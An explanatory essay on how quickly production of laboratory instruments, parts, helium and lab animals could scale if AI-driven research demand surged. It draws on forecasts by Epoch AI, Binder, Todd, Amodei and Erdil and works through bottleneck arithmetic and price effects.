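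A new laboratory needs nearly everything on its list before it can work normally, so the items that take longest to obtain matter most. But it doesn't need to own all of them. Ten chemistry laboratories can share one high-field magnet, and many laboratories never use monkeys in their research. Doubling the number of laboratories is therefore easier than doubling the supply of every item in the table.

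### What happens when demand for machines suddenly jumps

There seems to be no published forecast of how fast laboratory supplies could grow. The nearest equivalents are about robots, which also combine electronics with precision parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at earlier jumps in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. American and European artillery shell production went from roughly no growth to 1.7-fold a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. At 1.7-fold a year, output doubles in 16 months and rises tenfold in a little over four years.

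In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If output of an instrument normally grows 5% a year, it would then double every 10 to 22 months, faster than the table suggests. That looks optimistic for laboratory goods, because no large, idle industry could switch to electron optics the way car factories switched to tanks under wartime government orders. The multiplier for drone production, given on the same page, was only about 1.2. American synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

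Denain and Rivière also lower their own estimate to account for factory construction time and scarce components. Historical growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027, but Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

How long a factory takes to build depends heavily on where it is. One estimate is that a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were no constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Most of the leading makers of microscopes, mass spectrometers and NMR magnets build them in Europe, Japan or the United States, so the longer time applies to them. Chinese makers would have an advantage if demand rose quickly, though they would still have to match the quality of the leading makers' instruments.

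The report's method for finding scarce parts also works for instruments:

most machines per year = world output of a part / number of that part in each machine

A humanoid robot needs about six planetary reducers, compact gearboxes that let a fast motor turn a joint with enough force. Manufacturers make around 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If other industries gave up their share, robot production could grow to about 30 times its 2025 level before gearbox supply limited it.

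Cryo-electron microscopes have no such room to grow. Each high-end model fitted with an energy filter needs one filter, so the 2019 output of 100 to 120 filters a year limited production to that many of these microscopes. Chips and vacuum pumps are more like the gearboxes. World output is far larger than instrument makers need, but chip factories and data centres also need these parts. If instrument makers had priority, they could therefore grow a long way before shared parts ran short, but parts made only for them would limit growth much sooner.

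### Could an automated economy double every year?

The fastest forecasts assume AI that can do all human work, including physical work through robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how quickly such an economy could copy itself, using American statistics on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output would double roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods. If half went to consumption, output would double every 20 months.

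*The AI industrial explosion* is a more technical series by the same researcher. Part 1 finds that the one-year figure is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. Part 3 allows production methods to adapt to robots and gives a central estimate of four to eight months.

The table uses the installed-base formula to calculate how such rates would affect laboratories. It starts with 100 instruments in use and 10 delivered a year, and assumes output begins growing immediately.

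| Growth in output | Output reaches ten times its old level | Instruments in use double | Instruments in use rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 8.8 years | 6.8 years | 13.6 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Doubling every six months | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |

Even if output doubled every year, the number of instruments in use would take more than six years to rise tenfold. By then makers would be delivering about 76 times as many instruments a year as at the start, far more than needed to replace old ones. A sensible maker would build that much capacity only if its factories could switch to other products afterwards.

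Binder's yearly doubling also applies to an economy already reorganised around machinery, metals and energy. That reorganisation would take time because today's economy makes few robots and machine tools are scarce. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for overall production and about four years for electricity generation. During those years, the ranges for instruments in the earlier table may be roughly right, and investors building robot factories would compete with instrument makers for the same precision parts.

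Averages for 402 industries can obscure a small bottleneck. When a reader of part 1 suggested that chip production might hold everything back, the reply was that chips are too small a share of physical capital, though a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck. The energy filter, for example, barely shows up in national statistics, but a microscope maker can't ship a filtered microscope without it. A fully automated economy could presumably build more filter factories, but someone would have to notice the shortage early enough.

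Rapid growth elsewhere would also make waiting more expensive. Part 1 points out that, at these growth rates, money tied up in a two-year construction project could more than double if it were invested in something else. Specialised machinery can have a lead time of over a year, so goods that depend on it would cost relatively more and attract less investment.

### Todd's car factories

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates by weight that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so converting half of that capacity would yield roughly 840 million robots a year. Todd thinks this could happen in under five years, but says it could also take much longer. For new factories, the lower bound on growth is about 30% a year, a rate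 many large companies have sustained.

The argument by weight doesn't apply to scientific instruments, because steel doesn't limit the supply of mass spectrometers. One of Todd's readers objected that it doesn't suit robots either. The reader said a better comparison is precision machines such as chip-making chambers and surgical robots, which workers still build largely by hand, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years. The industry to convert to making instruments would be chip-tool making, but its firms already have more orders than they can fill.

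Todd's lower bound for robots, 30% growth a year, looks like a fair central guess for how fast instrument output could grow without advanced AI. At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years and rises tenfold in 8.8. Both times fall within the ranges given earlier for mass spectrometers and cryo-electron microscopes.

Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. Twice as fast would mean doubling microscope output in one to two years, which seems possible if AI solved the problems with parts and training. Ten times as fast would mean doubling it in about two and a half to five months, less time than it now takes to build a single microscope, so AI would have to change how factories make microscopes, not just organise the factories better. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* expected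 even faster growth, guessing that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence.

### Amodei and Erdil on physical limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because too much would have to go right the first time, including "designing microscopes or expensive lab facilities". Experiments and hardware take a minimum amount of time, and researchers have to repeat some of them before they learn enough.

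Amodei would get around the delay by doing many things in parallel, but a laboratory that runs ten experiments at once instead of one after another needs more equipment at the same time. Suppose tenfold progress takes ten times as many experiments. By the earlier estimate, longer running hours could give laboratories 3.4 times as much work from the instruments they own, so they would need about three times as many instruments. Reaching that number would take a little over four years if output doubled every year, and nearly nine at 30% annual growth. Amodei's forecast could still hold despite a shortage of equipment, but much of the progress would have to come in the later years.

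AI might also reduce the number of experiments that research needs. Amodei argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that small teams with little money often make them. If AI mainly helps researchers see what others have missed, progress could be much faster than growth in the supply of instruments. The argument is weaker for drug development, where each candidate needs its own tests.

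Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected a much later start in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), with a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He didn't expect growth to speed up much until AI had automated a large part of the economy, because progress also needs data, computing power and physical capital. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he responded to the idea of building a separate economy of robot factories in a desert by saying that even doubling the chip industry's supply chain would be "very hard work", since its inputs come from all over the world. After broad automation, though, he expected economies to grow by more than 30% a year.

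Erdil's forecasts have since moved earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50%.

The history of laboratory goods supports part of Erdil's argument. In the interview, he and Tamay Besiroglu stressed that people learn to make things by making them, and both the REBCO tape makers and Bruker needed years of practice before they could move quickly. But the same history shows that the supply of one product can grow before the whole economy does. REBCO output rose tenfold while the rest of manufacturing continued as usual, because a few customers badly wanted the tape.

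### Which steps could AI shorten?

Design is the most obvious step that AI could speed up, since much of the three to ten years that a newcomer might need to develop a direct electron detector is engineering work. The newcomer would still have to wait for a chip factory to make each prototype, and then test it in a microscope.

Replacing a scarce part works the same way. Suppose an instrument maker needs two months to find a substitute chip and redesign the circuit board, three to get the new boards made and one to test them. If AI does the first step ten times as fast, the total falls from 6 months to 4.2. That 30% saving would help in a shortage, but speeding up the first step further could save at most another 0.2 months.

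Better planning could do more than that. Suppose AI monitored every supplier and ordered early enough to raise each part's chance of arriving on time from 99% to 99.9%. In the earlier example of an instrument with 100 parts, the chance of all of them arriving on time would rise from 37% to 90%. The factory could ship many more instruments on schedule without adding machines. But suppliers would have to share their stock levels, which many keep secret.

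AI could train assemblers too, by showing them each step and checking their work through a camera. Denain and Rivière expect most workers in a robot factory to learn their jobs while the factory is under construction. Aligning an electron microscope or winding a magnet takes more skill, but few people do this work, so halving their training time would help a lot.

Robots might eventually do the assembly. Instrument makers build small numbers of many different models, so a dedicated automatic line rarely recoups its cost, and a general-purpose robot that can switch between tasks would suit them better. Instrument makers would need only hundreds of these robots, and about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, so the limit would be the robots' skill rather than their number. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but assembling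 electron optics is much harder. Robots that could do the work round the clock would give a one-shift factory several times its present capacity, if it could get enough parts.

Construction could also speed up. Part 1 suggests that robot crews working round the clock might build a factory in three to six months. But Thermo Fisher's extra building in Eindhoven was in the grid operator's queue for an electricity connection, and faster construction wouldn't have shortened that wait.

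### What would stay slow

Helium supply is hard to expand quickly because a company has to find a deposit, get permits, drill and build a purification plant. AI can help with the search and the design, but most helium will still come from natural gas. An industrial boom powered by gas would therefore increase helium supply as a byproduct. If the boom ran on solar and nuclear power instead, demand for helium could rise while gas production didn't. A closure of the Strait of Hormuz would also disrupt helium shipments, and better engineering couldn't reopen it.

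Breeding limits how quickly the supply of laboratory animals can grow. If each adult female macaque raises 0.6 infants a year from the age of four, and 5% of the animals die each year, a colony that keeps every daughter grows by about 12% a year and doubles in about six years. During that time the breeder can sell only males. Better veterinary care might raise the growth rate slightly.

Approvals cause a different kind of delay, because people could decide to shorten it. The body that sets American drug standards accepted the substitute for horseshoe crab blood about four years after its European counterpart, although the science was the same. AI could prepare the evidence faster and perhaps make it more convincing. But some tests have to run for a fixed time. Showing that a reagent keeps for two years requires either waiting two years or trusting a faster test as a proxy.

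Amodei notes that people can later find ways around limits that are fixed in the short run. Finding such alternatives seems the most promising use of AI for biological materials. Besides designing binding proteins, AI might find serum-free media for more cell types, which would help supply more than any attempt to collect more serum.

### Would high prices solve the problem?

Shortages of manufactured goods tend not to last, because high prices encourage suppliers to make more and customers to use less. Customers and governments paid for swab machines, tip moulds and REBCO plants, and output then rose. Binder likewise expects rising prices to bring idle factories back into use at the start of an industrial boom.

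But the delay can be long, and until new capacity opens, higher prices only change who gets the goods. Suppose makers can build 100 microscopes a year, universities want 80, and drug companies and AI laboratories want 60. If the price rises until buyers drop 40 orders, most of those orders will probably be from universities. The new laboratories would get their microscopes while total output stayed at 100. Someone who counted only AI-run laboratories would wrongly conclude that supply had kept up with demand.

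Shortages of by-products and animals can last for years, because even very high prices didn't lead anyone to build a dedicated acetonitrile plant or make macaques breed faster. A rich laboratory can get scarce supplies sooner by paying more, but only if another laboratory goes without, so rich laboratories can't all do this at once.

Prices still affect how people use the existing supply. If no laboratory recycled helium today and all of them began to recover 85%, ten times as many instruments would need only 1.5 times as much helium as research buys now. The real saving would be smaller because some laboratories already recycle. Even so, money spent on recovery would support far more new laboratories than money spent on outbidding chip makers for helium.

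In the electronics shortage of 2021–2022, instrument makers mostly made customers wait instead of raising prices much. Higher prices would have increased supply only if the extra money had reached the firm whose part was scarce. If a shortage of energy filters is delaying microscopes, raising the microscope's price by 50% mainly increases the assembler's profit and gives the filter maker no new reason to hire. A buyer who badly wanted more microscopes might do better to pay the filter maker for its next production line.
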